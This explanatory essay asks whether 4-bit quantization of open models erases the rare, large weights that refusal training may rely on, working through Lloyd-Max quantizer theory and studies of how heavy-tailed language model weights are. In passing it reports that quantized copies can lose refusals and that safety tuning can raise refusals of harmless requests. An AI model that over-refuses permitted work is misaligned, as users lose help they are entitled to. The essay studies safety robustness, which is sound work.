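# Does minimum-error weight quantization preserve the rare, large weights on which safety fine-tuning may depend?

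## Quantized models, refusal training and the question of the tail

A large language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, and a company that releases an open model releases a file of them. The developer usually tests the model with each weight stored at 16 bits, but many people who run it on a laptop or phone use a smaller copy with about 4 bits per weight, often made by someone else. Quantization produces this copy by storing each weight as one of a small set of values. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, points out that a third party can quantize a model with a single command, and that people usually check only whether the copy is still capable.

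Quantized copies are common. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analyzed the download logs of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Among the most popular models, the quantized share of downloads rose from 3.8% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. These figures include image and speech models, and downloads are only a rough proxy for users. Chat models on home computers usually come in GGUF, the file format of the program llama.cpp, and *The ATOM Report* (2026) notes that re-uploads in this format are especially frequent for small, popular models.

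There is also no single "4-bit version" of a given model. Wang and Buyya (2026), in *EvoCache*, examined the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026. Of the 100 most popular language models, 61 were available from at least two independent publishers. The files were grouped by model and quantization setting, and 724 of the 738 groups with files from different publishers contained no two identical files. A file's presence in a registry also does not show that anyone tested it. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, found no record of a functional test in the registries examined, and found that seven of 305 files in one official library solved almost none of 164 programming tasks.

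Those files failed visibly, but the fault is harder to notice in a copy that still writes good code and refuses fewer harmful requests. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) lists several earlier reports of lost safety behaviour after quantization, though Kaya cites audits with conflicting results.

### Rounding to sixteen levels

A weight matrix is a rectangular table of weights. A layer of the model multiplies a list of input numbers by the matrix, so each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights, and a model has many such matrices.

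Four bits can distinguish 2⁴ = 16 values. These are the levels, the values to which a quantizer can round a weight. The simplest scheme takes a block of neighbouring weights, say 32 or 64 of them, chooses a step size *s* for the block, and rounds each weight *w* to a whole multiple of *s*. In the notation of Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training*, with the levels centred on zero, this is

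ŵ = *s* · clamp(round(*w*/*s*), −8, 7)

where "clamp" replaces anything beyond the ends of the range with the nearest end.

Suppose *s* is 0.01. A weight of 0.034 becomes 0.03, and its rounding error (the rounded weight minus the original) is −0.004. Every weight between 0.025 and 0.035 rounds to 0.03, and that interval is the cell of the level 0.03. A weight of 0.004 falls in the zero cell and becomes 0. A weight of 0.12 exceeds the largest level, 0.07, so the quantizer clips it to 0.07, an error of −0.05. Distortion is the average squared error, and the clipped weight accounts for almost 99% of it in this example.

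Many formats avoid clipping by absmax scaling, which sets the step from the largest absolute value in the block. With 0.12 as the largest value, the step becomes about 0.017 and the large weight keeps nearly its original value, but small weights are rounded more coarsely. A weight of 0.008, which would have become 0.01 before, now rounds to zero.

The levels need not be evenly spaced either. A Lloyd-Max quantizer places them to minimize distortion for a given distribution and number of levels. Orr, Ribar and Luschi (2025), in *Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation*, explain why squared error matters. If the rounding errors are small, the change in the model's output probabilities is roughly a sum of squared errors, each multiplied by how sensitive the output is to that weight. If the sensitivity is treated as constant within a matrix, minimizing plain squared error minimizes this sum. This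 is a convenient approximation, but the sensitivity is an average over some dataset of inputs, so a weight that matters a great deal for refusing, but little for everything else, gets no special protection.

Quantization saves about as much memory as the arithmetic suggests. *Gemma 3 QAT Models* (Willison, 2025) reports Google's figures for its Gemma 3 model with 27 billion weights, which takes 54 GB at 16 bits per weight and 14.1 GB at 4. The 4-bit weights alone would take 13.5 GB, but a quantized file must also store the step sizes. Kaya's default format, for instance, uses 4.5 bits per weight including the step sizes.

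Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a finished model without further training. Quantization-aware training rounds them while the model is still learning, so that the model can adapt. The training program keeps a full-precision copy of the weights, uses a rounded version to compute each output, and then adjusts the full-precision copy as though the rounding had not happened. It ignores the rounding in this last step because rounding is a step function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere and so can't guide the adjustment. *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (2025) describes using this method for a small model after rounding a trained checkpoint directly caused a severe loss of quality. Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* are another example.

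Some developers now start rounding weights early enough to overlap with refusal training. The Chinese lab Moonshot used 4-bit weights in its Kimi K3 model from supervised fine-tuning onward (Kimi, 2026), and *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes the same choice for the expert layers that hold most of that model's weights. Refusal training during or after that stage already runs on rounded weights. Lost refusals are therefore mainly a concern for post-training quantization, where rounding comes last and no later training corrects for it.

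### How a model learns to refuse, and how researchers score it

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text but does not reliably teach it to refuse requests. Safety fine-tuning, which comes later, trains the model to refuse harmful requests, among other things.

The most direct method is supervised training, in which developers pair harmful prompts with refusals, mix these pairs into ordinary questions and answers, and train the model to give each target reply a higher probability. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which a mix with about 5% refusal pairs was often enough to make the model reply safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) defines the training loss as α times the loss on harmful prompts plus (1 − α) times the loss on harmless ones. A larger α favours safety but may reduce usefulness.

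Preference training uses two replies to the same prompt, one better than the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, without a separate model to score replies. For safety, the preferred reply can be a refusal. The model in *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) learned from refusals it had produced itself under a special system prompt. Its developers chose these over a collection of human-written refusals.

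In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and training reinforces those that receive a high reward. The reward can come from a fixed rule or from a second model trained on preferences. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a reward model of the second kind, trained on comparisons that rank a safe reply above an unsafe one when the prompt is harmful, and a helpful reply above a refusal when it is harmless.

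Each method changes the weights, and the weight update is the difference between the weights after training and before it. None of these training objectives has a term that singles out large weights, so whether refusal comes to depend on them has to be measured in the trained model.

The refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses. The attack success rate is the share of attempts to extract harmful content that succeed. These attempts often use prompts written to get around the refusal training. Both rates need to be read alongside the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the first two. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that the same instruction tuning that lowers attack success also raises refusals of benign prompts, and *RISA* (2026) cites a similar effect from excessive safety tuning.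 So a 4-bit copy with a lower attack success rate may have become safer, or may just refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

Measured refusal rates also depend on how a study identifies refusals. Searching for stock apologies is easy, but some replies apologize and then comply. Many studies use another language model as a judge, but judges also make mistakes. Kaya compared a judge with hand labels on three models, after supplying the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and the two agreed on 78% to 90% of replies. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge found harmful content in 21.1% of replies, while the hand labels found it in 38.3%. Much of that gap came from replies that hit the length limit just as they began to comply. Because these measurements are rough, a difference of a few percentage points between a model and its quantized copy needs cautious interpretation.

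### The tail hypothesis

A distribution is heavy-tailed when very large values occur far more often than in a normal distribution of the same variance. The Student-t distribution is a standard example, and one of the three that Orr and colleagues use to model weights. Its tails get heavier as its "degrees of freedom" parameter decreases.

A normal variable lands more than six standard deviations from its mean about 2 times in a billion. A Student-t variable with 5 degrees of freedom and the same variance does so about 0.06% of the time. In a matrix of 16.8 million weights, the normal distribution would most likely produce no such value, while the Student-t would produce nearly 10,000. Weights like these, many times the typical size in their matrix or block, are called outlier weights.

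The tail hypothesis is the claim that quantized models lose safety because their quantizers misrepresent rare large weights that safety fine-tuning depends on. It has five links:

1. A quantizer that minimizes distortion misrepresents rare large values.
2. The quantizers in actual use are of this kind.
3. The weights of language models are heavy-tailed.
4. Safety fine-tuning depends on the large weights.
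5. The measured loss of refusal comes from errors on those weights.

The explanation requires all five claims to be true. Even if each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be about one in three.

The first link is less obvious than it sounds, because two effects oppose each other. Rare values contribute little to an average, but squaring makes a large error count for a lot, as the clipped weight above shows. *QWHA* (2025), which concerns fine-tuning of quantized models, gives some support to the general idea that outlier weights suffer. It reports that large weights often get clipped at 4 bits, which causes big errors, and that accuracy is highly sensitive to them. However, this finding concerns accuracy rather than refusal, and it comes from a quantizer that clips.

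The fourth link has to be that refusal depends on the large weights more than other behaviour does. If damage to those weights hurt every ability about equally, the quantized model would be worse all round, and its lost refusals would need no separate explanation. The fifth link is a causal claim, and it could be false even if the other four hold, for example if errors in the millions of ordinary weights did most of the harm.

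*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) argues that reconstruction error, the mismatch between the original and the quantized model that quantizers usually minimize, gives no signal to protect safety behaviour. This is weaker than the claim that safety depends on rare, large weights, though the two are easy to confuse. It could be true even in a model with no outlier weights, because refusal might depend on weights of ordinary size, and a quantizer that does not account for refusal could still damage them. Evidence that quantization harms refusal therefore supports the weaker claim but gives little support to the claim about large weights.

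### Three other things called tails or outliers

In the tail hypothesis, "tail" refers to the sizes of individual weights. The word is also used for at least three other things, and it is easy to mistakenly apply a result about one to another.

A heavy-tailed singular-value spectrum is no evidence that a matrix has heavy-tailed weights. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each spread over its rows and columns, and the singular values are the strengths of those patterns. Some patterns can be much stronger than the rest even when no single weight stands out. If every entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix equals 0.01, the matrix has one singular value of about 41 and the others are all zero. A matrix can also have an outlier weight that barely affects its largest singular value. In a random normal matrix of the same size, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the largest singular value is about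 2.6. Setting a single entry to 0.5 creates a weight 25 standard deviations from the mean but leaves that value almost unchanged.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes from a particular input, so they change with every prompt while the weights stay fixed. Song and colleagues describe how a small number of tokens can produce activations so large that they take up most of the range, leaving the rest with poor resolution. This is a serious problem when activations are rounded. A format that rounds only the weights avoids it, but large activations still matter indirectly because the error in a layer's output is the weights' rounding error multiplied by the layer's input. Rounding a small weight can therefore cause more output error than rounding a large one if the small weight is multiplied by a much larger activation.

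Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, argue that stock refusals are an "outlier mode" of a model's output, meaning a narrow set of near-identical replies that are improbable under the original model. Training instils these replies quickly, they argue, and later fine-tuning easily overwrites them. Their evidence concerns the wording of replies and how well safe behaviour survives further training, and it has no bearing on whether the weights behind a refusal are large.

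## How a minimum-error quantizer places its levels, and what happens to large values

The first step in the tail hypothesis is the mathematical claim that a minimum-distortion quantizer misrepresents rare large values. We can check this with some calculus, without a language model. Most of the theory comes from telephone engineering in the 1940s and 1950s, when engineers began to transmit speech as a stream of rounded voltage readings and had to decide where to place the levels. The problem is the same for weights. We measure weights in standard deviations from a mean of zero, so "a weight of 3" is three standard deviations from the mean.

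### Two conditions for the best levels

Let f(x) be the probability density of the weights, and let q₁ to q_N be the N levels in increasing order. The distortion is a sum over the cells:

D = Σₖ ∫ (x − qₖ)² f(x) dx, where the k-th integral runs over the cell of qₖ

Finding the best levels and the best cells together is hard, but finding either one is easy if the other stays fixed.

Suppose the levels are fixed. A weight x adds (x − q)² for whichever level q it rounds to, so it should round to the nearest one. The boundary between two neighbouring cells therefore lies midway between their levels:

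bₖ = (qₖ + qₖ₊₁)/2

Now suppose the cells are fixed and the levels can move. Setting the derivative of D with respect to qₖ to zero gives ∫ (x − qₖ) f(x) dx = 0 over the cell. Each level is then the mean of the weights in its cell:

qₖ = ∫ x f(x) dx / ∫ f(x) dx

Lloyd (1982) derived both conditions in *Least Squares Quantization in PCM*. He had presented the work at a conference in 1957 but never finished the numerical tables, so it circulated inside Bell Laboratories for 25 years. Max (1960) reached the same conditions independently in *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, and the quantizer is now named after both men. Gray and Neuhoff (1998), in *Quantization*, trace the conditions back to a 1955 study of gauges by Łukaszewicz and Steinhaus.

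The two conditions also give a procedure that starts with any boundaries, sets each level to the mean of its cell, moves each boundary midway between the new levels on either side, and repeats these two steps. Neither step can increase the distortion.

Suppose a four-level quantizer for a standard normal distribution starts with boundaries at 0 and ±2. Placing each level at the mean of its cell gives levels of ±0.72 and ±2.37, with a distortion of 0.245. Moving the outer boundaries midway between adjacent levels puts them at ±1.55. The cell means become ±0.63 and ±1.98, and the distortion falls to 0.170. Another round lowers it to 0.137. The procedure settles at levels of ±0.453 and ±1.510, with a distortion of 0.1175. The outermost levels started much too far out, at ±2.37, and moved inward with each round.

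Both conditions can hold at a point that doesn't minimize the error. Gray and Neuhoff report Fleischer's 1964 result that if the logarithm of the density is concave, only one point satisfies both conditions and the iteration finds it. *Novel Near-Optimal Scalar Quantizers with Exponential Decay Rate and Global Convergence* (Anavangot and Kumar, 2018) cites a proof that the iteration also converges exponentially fast in such cases. The normal distribution meets this requirement, but the Student-t distribution doesn't, because the logarithm of its density is convex in the tails. For heavy-tailed weights, the result may therefore depend on the starting point.

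The procedure works without a formula for f. As Orr and colleagues note, it can run directly on a list of weights, where it is the same as one-dimensional k-means clustering.

### The high-resolution approximation

The conditions give no general formula for the levels or the distortion. High-resolution theory gives one by assuming that there are so many levels that f is nearly constant across each cell.

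Let λ(x) be the level density, the fraction of all levels per unit length near x. A short interval of length dx then holds Nλ(x) dx levels, so the cells near x have width 1/(Nλ(x)). If weights are spread evenly over a cell of width Δ and the level is at its centre, the average squared error is Δ²/12. Averaging this over all weights gives

D ≈ (1/12N²) ∫ f(x)/λ(x)² dx

This is Bennett's integral, named after the Bell Laboratories engineer who published it in 1948. Gersho's *Asymptotically Optimal Block Quantization* states its two assumptions. The first is that there are many levels. The second, which matters a great deal for the tail, is that values beyond the range of the levels add negligible distortion.

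What λ makes the integral smallest? The levels are a fixed budget, since λ must integrate to 1. At the best allocation, moving a few levels from one place to another gains nothing, so the benefit of an extra level must be the same everywhere. That benefit is proportional to f/λ³, the derivative of f/λ² apart from a constant factor. Setting it equal everywhere gives

λ(x) ∝ f(x)^(1/3)

Sun and Goyal (2012), in *Distributed Quantization Networks*, reach the same rule through Hölder's inequality, a route that also proves the minimum is global. Substituting the rule into Bennett's integral gives the Panter-Dite formula, published in 1951:

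D ≈ (1/12N²) (∫ f(x)^(1/3) dx)³

For a normal distribution with variance 1, the right-hand side is 2.72/N². At 16 levels (4 bits) that is about 0.0106, which is 12% above the exact value of about 0.0095 from Max's tables. This is close for an approximation that assumes infinitely many levels, but at 2 levels it gives nearly double the true value.

| Levels | Outermost level | Least distortion | Least distortion with even spacing | High-resolution estimate | Error on a weight of 6 |
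|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.363 | 0.363 | 0.680 | 5.20 |
| 4 | 1.51 | 0.118 | 0.119 | 0.170 | 4.49 |
| 8 | 2.15 | 0.0345 | 0.0374 | 0.0425 | 3.85 |
| 16 | 2.73 | 0.0095 | 0.0115 | 0.0106 | 3.27 |
| 32 | 3.26 | 0.0025 | 0.0035 | 0.0027 | 2.74 |

The outermost levels and both columns of least distortion come from Max and assume a normal distribution. Each doubling of the number of levels moves the outermost ones outward by only about half to three-quarters of a standard deviation. Most of the new levels go between the old ones, because a normal distribution has so little probability further out.

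### Is the tail neglected?

Individual large weights get larger errors. The cell width is proportional to f^(−1/3), where f is the density of the weights, so cells widen as the density falls. If the weights are normally distributed, the density at three standard deviations is 90 times lower than at zero, and the cells are about 4.5 times as wide. The average squared error of a weight there is about 20 times that of a weight near zero.

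For normally distributed weights, the cells at three standard deviations are 4.5 times as wide as those at the centre. They would be 90 times as wide if level density were proportional to probability density. Making it proportional to the cube root of probability density instead shifts levels from the centre towards the tail. The resulting level density is also normal, with three times the variance. Only 0.27% of weights lie beyond three standard deviations, but in the limit of many levels 8.3% of the levels do, about 31 times the tail's share of the weights.

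The tail's share of the distortion is also 8.3%, because every cell contributes about equally to the total. Panter and Dite noticed this equality in 1951. It follows from the cube-root rule, under which f/λ² is proportional to λ. Cells in the tail hold fewer weights than cells near zero, but the errors on those weights are larger.

With 16 levels, none lies beyond ±3, but the pattern is similar. The two outermost cells, which begin at ±2.40, hold 1.6% of the weights, use two of the 16 levels and cause about 16% of the total distortion. Weights beyond ±3 cause about 11% of the total distortion.

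Unlike absolute error, relative error under a minimum-distortion quantizer is smaller for large weights than for small ones, until a weight goes well past the outermost level. A weight of 2.4 moves by at most 0.33, or 14% of its size, while a weight of 0.01 becomes 0.13, thirteen times its original value.

Some quantizers do place too few levels in the tail. One natural design gives every cell the same probability so that each level is used equally often. This makes λ proportional to f rather than to its cube root. With 16 such cells and a normal distribution, the outermost levels are at ±1.97 and the distortion is about 0.022, more than twice the minimum. Over four-fifths of that distortion comes from the two outermost cells. Orr and colleagues tested a range of exponents, including these two, on simulated data and found that the cube root worked best and performed about as well as Lloyd-Max.

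A quantizer that minimizes squared error puts more levels in the tail than one that uses all its levels equally often. The simple version of the first link is therefore wrong, because minimizing squared error does not by itself make a quantizer ignore the tail.

### Isolated values and very few levels

A minimum-error quantizer can still represent some values very poorly, as in an example that Lloyd credits to J. L. Kelly. Take a scale from −1 to 1, spread 10% of the values evenly over the lower half and 90% evenly over the upper half, and allow two levels. Levels at −½ and ½ satisfy both conditions, but total distortion is lowest with levels at 0 and ⅔. Every negative value then rounds to zero, and this tenth of the values causes half of the total distortion. The total is still lower than with levels at −½ and ½ because distortion falls more in the upper half than it rises in the lower half.

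The same trade-off determines whether a minimum-error quantizer with 16 levels uses one of them for an outlier weight. Reserving a level for outliers leaves 15 for the other weights. According to Max's tables, going from 16 levels to 15 raises the distortion for a normal distribution from 0.0095 to 0.0107, or by about 0.0012 per weight.

In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of otherwise normal weights that share one set of levels, a single outlier that misses the nearest level by *d* standard deviations adds *d*² divided by 16.8 million to the mean squared error. Reserving a level for it would add 0.0012 to the error on the other weights, so this would reduce the total error only if *d* exceeded about 144. An isolated weight at 6 standard deviations, or even 50, therefore does not get its own level. Weights at 6 each miss the outermost level by 3.27, so there would have to be about 1,900 of them before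 reserving a level reduced the total error.

Large values can be neglected only when they are too rare to affect the average error, which is a much narrower problem than the tail hypothesis suggests. A heavy tail containing many weights does affect the average. The effect of a rare value also depends on how many weights share a set of levels. In a block of 64 weights, one outlier is 1.6% of the block, so its error is not negligible in the block's average.

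### A quantizer built for the wrong distribution

A more serious loss occurs when the designer assumes a normal distribution but the weights follow a different one. Max wrote that very large values are "sufficiently improbable so that their influence is slight", which is true for a normal distribution.

Suppose instead that the weights follow a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and the same variance. About 0.057% of them have magnitudes above 6. With the 16 levels designed for a normal distribution, each of these weights rounds to ±2.73, an error of at least 3.27. Together they add at least 0.00057 × 3.27², or about 0.006, to the distortion. Integrating the squared error over all weights beyond ±6 raises the figure to about 0.016, which is more than the quantizer's total distortion on the normal weights it was designed for.

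The total distortion on these Student-t weights is about 0.040, four times the value for normal weights, and the two outermost cells account for about four-fifths of it. The weights in those cells average 3.2 in absolute value, so rounding shrinks them by nearly 0.5 on average. A Lloyd-Max quantizer designed for the weights' actual distribution would not have this bias, because each level would be the mean of its cell.

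Solving the two conditions for the Student-t distribution moves the outermost level from 2.73 to about 6.3 and halves the distortion to about 0.020. A weight of 6 then has an error of about 0.3. But moving levels outward also widens the cells next to zero from 0.26 to about 0.32, which makes the squared errors of ordinary small weights about 50% larger.

Both designs minimize distortion. The normal design misrepresents the large weights because it uses the wrong f, and minimizing the error on the true distribution would have corrected this. Whether the first link holds therefore depends on how the quantizer's levels were chosen. Running the Lloyd-Max iteration on the weights themselves or fitting a heavier-tailed distribution avoids the mismatch. Levels copied from a table for normal data may not avoid it, although absmax scaling changes the problem by stretching the levels to reach the largest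 weight in each block.

### How heavy a tail the theory can handle

Quantizer tables for distributions with heavier tails than the normal have existed since at least 1977, when the NASA technical report *Minimum distortion quantizers* applied Max's algorithm to two-sided exponential and gamma distributions as well as the normal.

The Panter-Dite formula gives higher distortion for distributions with heavier tails. At variance 1, as the number of levels N grows, the distortion approaches 1/N² for a uniform distribution, 2.72/N² for a normal, 4.5/N² for a two-sided exponential and 6.58/N² for a Student-t with 5 degrees of freedom.

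The formula requires ∫ f^(1/3) dx to be finite. A Student-t density with ν degrees of freedom falls off as |x|^−(ν+1), so its cube root falls off as |x|^−(ν+1)/3. The integral is finite only if this exponent is less than −1, so ν must be greater than 2. A Student-t distribution has finite variance under the same condition. At ν = 2 or below, any finite set of levels has infinite expected distortion. A real matrix has finitely many weights, so its average distortion is finite, but a few of the largest weights could dominate it.

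With few levels, the cube-root rule can become inaccurate well before that point. Orr and colleagues found that at 4 bits it "breaks down" for Student-t data when they scaled the weights by their typical size rather than by their maximum.

The case of 5 degrees of freedom shows how this can happen. The cube root of a Student-t density is proportional to another Student-t density with (ν − 2)/3 degrees of freedom. For ν = 5 this is 1, which gives the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no variance. Dividing it into 16 parts of equal probability puts the outermost cell boundaries at ±8.7, whereas the Lloyd-Max conditions put them at about ±5. Only about one weight in 10,000 has a magnitude above 8.7, so the approximation gives the tail too much by assigning two of the 16 levels to these weights.

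Squared error is unsuitable for distributions without a finite variance. In *A Framework for Lossy Compression of Heavy-Tailed Sources*, Ezzeddine, Fahs and Abou-Faycal replace it with a measure they call strength. In the version for Cauchy sources, the strength of an error *e* is the number *s* for which the average of ln(1 + *e*²/*s*²) equals ln 4. They give an algorithm for designing quantizers that minimize strength, and find that a Cauchy source needs more levels than a normal one for the same quality.

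A quantizer designed for heavy tails in this sense doesn't necessarily preserve large weights better. Under squared error, an error of 100*s* counts 100 times as much as an error of 10*s*, but under the logarithmic measure it counts only about twice as much. The logarithmic measure stays finite because it penalizes enormous errors less, which would make it a poor choice if a few enormous weights were essential for refusal.

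### When rare levels can have longer codes

So far every level has used the same number of bits. If a program compresses the rounded weights losslessly, it can give common levels short codes and rare levels long ones. The limit is then on the average code length, which is close to the entropy of the rounded weights, and the number of levels hardly matters.

Gish and Pierce (1968) showed in *Asymptotically efficient quantizing* that evenly spaced levels are then best in the high-resolution limit, whatever the distribution. Gray and Neuhoff point out that there can even be infinitely many levels, so no value lies out of range.

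For normally distributed weights, an endless grid with a step of 0.34 has about the same distortion as the 16 Lloyd-Max levels, and ideal compression would store the rounded weights in about 3.6 bits each on average. Every weight, even one as large as 6, would have an error of at most 0.17. A weight of 6 would need a code about 29 bits long, but such weights are so rare under a normal distribution that they would add almost nothing to the file size. A 4-bit quantizer's large errors on outliers therefore come partly from using exactly 4 bits for every weight.

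### Distortion counts importance only if someone supplies it

Everything up to this point treats an error of 0.1 as equally harmful in any weight. To change this, let w(x) be the importance of errors on weights of value x, and minimize the average of w(x) times the squared error. The boundaries stay midway between levels, but each level becomes a weighted mean of its cell. The high-resolution results carry over with f·w in place of f, so that

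λ(x) ∝ (f(x)·w(x))^(1/3)

Ang, Kim and Pilanci (2026) prove this result in *Optimal Scalar Quantization for Matrix Multiplication* and apply it to the product of two matrices. The product multiplies an error in one entry by the matching entry of the other matrix, so the right w(x) is the average square of the number that multiplies an entry of value x. If the two matching entries are independent, w is constant and the ordinary cube-root rule applies.

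If paired entries are correlated, large entries tend to be multiplied by other large entries, and the levels move outwards. For normal variables with a correlation above about 0.58, the level density has two peaks with a dip at zero. At a correlation of 0.9, the peaks are at ±1.33 standard deviations. As the correlation increases from 0 towards 1, the share of levels beyond three standard deviations rises from 8.3% to about 17%.

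A designer who knew that large weights mattered could use the same formula to give them more levels. Suppose the weights were normally distributed, and errors on those more than 3 standard deviations from the mean were 1,000 times as harmful as other errors. In the limit of many levels, the best quantizer would put about 48% of its levels in that tail, which holds 0.27% of the weights. An ordinary minimum-distortion quantizer would still put 8.3% there. It places levels using only the weights' distribution, so it can't account for whether refusal, or anything else, depends on the tail.

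Measuring importance for the wrong purpose could make matters worse. Sun and Goyal study quantizers for sensors whose readings feed into a later calculation. They measure importance by how strongly each reading affects the result, and they assign a single level to any range of values that has no effect. This is sensible if the data has no other use. But a designer who estimated importance from harmless text alone could likewise assign few levels to weights that matter only when a model refuses.

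Any such w(x) also depends only on a weight's value, not on its position in the model, so it averages over all weights that have the same value. Orr and colleagues describe a way to feed a separate sensitivity for every weight into the Lloyd-Max iteration, but the resulting levels are still shared. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of normal weights with 16 levels, even the least populated cell holds more than 100,000 weights. A weight of ordinary size that was crucial for refusal would therefore have almost no influence on its level. Fewer weights share an outlier's level, so if outliers as a group were important, a weighted quantizer could adjust its levels to suit them. Protecting an important weight of ordinary size requires identifying it by its position.

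## Whether language model weights are heavy-tailed

The third link in the tail hypothesis is easy to check, because anyone who downloads an open model has all of its weights. Several groups have measured how these weights are distributed, and their results conflict, sometimes for the same model.

Each layer of a Llama-type model has seven large weight matrices. Four belong to attention, which brings in information from earlier words. The query and key matrices determine which words count, and the value and output matrices carry their content. The gate, up and down matrices make up the feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Everything below concerns the weights as released, not weights rotated before rounding, which are nearly normally distributed.

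### Conflicting fits

In *Learning from Students*, Dotzel, Chen and colleagues (2024) fitted a normal and a Student-t distribution to the weights of each layer in about 30 networks, then averaged the Student-t's degrees of freedom over each network. The average was 6.8 for Llama-2-7B, 6.7 for OPT-1B and 7.3 for Yi-6B. They treat 10 as roughly the point where a Student-t becomes indistinguishable from a normal, and a few models, such as FLAN-T5 at 13.5, are above it.

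In *Distribution-Aware Companding Quantization of Large Language Models*, Radhakrishnan, Mohan and Sachdeva (2026) sampled a million weights from each matrix and compared them with normal, logistic and Laplace (two-sided exponential) distributions of the same variance. The logistic, whose tails are moderately heavier than a normal's, fitted best for 109 of 192 matrices in Llama-3-8B, compared with 77 for the normal and 6 for the Laplace. In Qwen-2.5-7B the counts were 111, 47 and 10.

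In *WaterSIC*, Lifar, Savkin and colleagues (2026) found weights much closer to normal. They measured fit by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In Llama-2-7B, the feed-forward, value and output matrices were within 1% of a normal distribution in every layer. The query and key matrices had slightly heavier tails, and a Laplace distribution fitted the key matrices better than a normal one in about half of the layers. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B showed the same pattern.

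The table compares these distributions at equal variance for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. The last column gives the size that, on average, one weight in the matrix would exceed.

| Distribution | Share beyond 3 standard deviations | Expected number beyond 6 | Largest weight, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.27% | 0.03 | 5.4 |
| Logistic | 0.86% | 630 | 9.6 |
| Laplace | 1.4% | 3,500 | 12 |
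| Student-t, 6.8 degrees of freedom | 0.94% | 3,600 | 21 |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 1.2% | 9,600 | 39 |

The logistic distribution and the Student-t with 6.8 degrees of freedom are nearly the same at three standard deviations, but the Student-t has almost six times as many weights beyond six standard deviations. A distribution can therefore fit most of a matrix's weights well and still be badly wrong about the largest ones.

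### Why the fits disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from which distributions each paper tested. Radhakrishnan and colleagues didn't try a Student-t, so their result shows only that the logistic fit better than the normal and the Laplace. By excess kurtosis, a measure of tail weight based on fourth powers, a logistic distribution matches a Student-t with 9 degrees of freedom, which is not far from the 6.8 that Dotzel and colleagues found for Llama-2-7B. Dotzel and colleagues compared only the normal and the Student-t. The Student-t includes the normal as a limiting case, so it should fit at least slightly better in almost every such comparison.

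The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance also barely reflects the extreme tail. If 0.1% of a matrix's weights moved from the middle of the distribution to 50 standard deviations, or to 5,000, the cumulative distribution would shift by at most 0.001. A matrix of 16.8 million weights could therefore contain more than 100,000 extreme outliers and still be within a distance of 0.01 from a normal distribution.

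The distance can be small even when the whole distribution is moderately heavy-tailed. A logistic distribution is about 2.3% from a normal of the same variance, but only about 0.95% from the closest normal. For a Student-t with 7 degrees of freedom, the distances are about 2.5% and 0.9%. Weights that follow either distribution could pass as "within 1% of normal", depending on how the normal was fitted.

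This may explain the conflict over Llama-2-7B. Dotzel and colleagues report that the best Student-t was closer to that model's weights than the best normal by 0.025 on average, so the normal must have been at least 2.5% away on average. Lifar and colleagues report distances from normal under 1% for five of the seven matrix types. If both groups used the same fitting method, the query and key matrices would have to average more than 6%, which is further from normal than a Student-t with 4 degrees of freedom. It seems more likely that the two groups set the width of the normal differently.

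The type of matrix matters too, but the studies don't agree on which type has the heaviest tail. In OPT-125M, a small and fairly old model, Dotzel and colleagues found the heaviest tail in the second feed-forward matrix, with 5.7 degrees of freedom, while query and key were both above 9. Query and key matrices also can't account for all the logistic fits in Llama-3-8B, because they are a minority of the model's matrices and the logistic distribution fit best in 57% of the matrices tested.

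### Rows with different scales

A matrix can look heavy-tailed even if the weights in each row are normally distributed, provided that some rows have a wider spread than others. When the rows are pooled, those with a narrow spread add many small weights to the centre, while those with a wide spread supply the tail.

For realistic scales, take those of Bingham (2026), in *LegoLM*, who reports that the standard deviations of Mistral-7B's layers range from about 0.007 to 0.020. Suppose that half the rows of one matrix had the smaller value and half the larger. The pooled variance is the average of the two variances, which gives a standard deviation of 0.0150. For any mixture of zero-mean normals, with σ² varying from row to row,

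excess kurtosis = 3 · Var(σ²) / (mean of σ²)²

The pooled weights have an excess kurtosis of 1.83, the same as a Student-t distribution with 7.3 degrees of freedom, whereas a normal distribution has zero. About 1.2% of the pooled weights lie beyond three standard deviations, more than four times the normal share. Someone who saw only the pooled histogram could reasonably report single-digit degrees of freedom, although no weight is unusual for its own row.

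The two distributions differ further out in the tails. Beyond six pooled standard deviations (0.090, or 4.5 standard deviations for the wider rows), a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would have about 58 weights, while the Student-t with matching kurtosis would have about 2,900. If the row variances instead followed a continuous inverse-gamma distribution, the pooled weights would follow a Student-t exactly, and no test on the pooled histogram could tell the two explanations apart.

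There is evidence that the weights in real models have mixed scales. Orr and colleagues plotted the weights of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and Phi 4 models after dividing each matrix by the typical size of its weights, and the tails looked closest to a Student-t. When they also used lossless compression, giving each channel (a row or column) its own scale worked better than one scale for the whole matrix, so the channels must differ in scale. Ding (2026), in *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, found a second population of unusually small weights in the early feed-forward layers of a Qwen model. In the block Ding examined, much of this population came from whole channels that training had suppressed.

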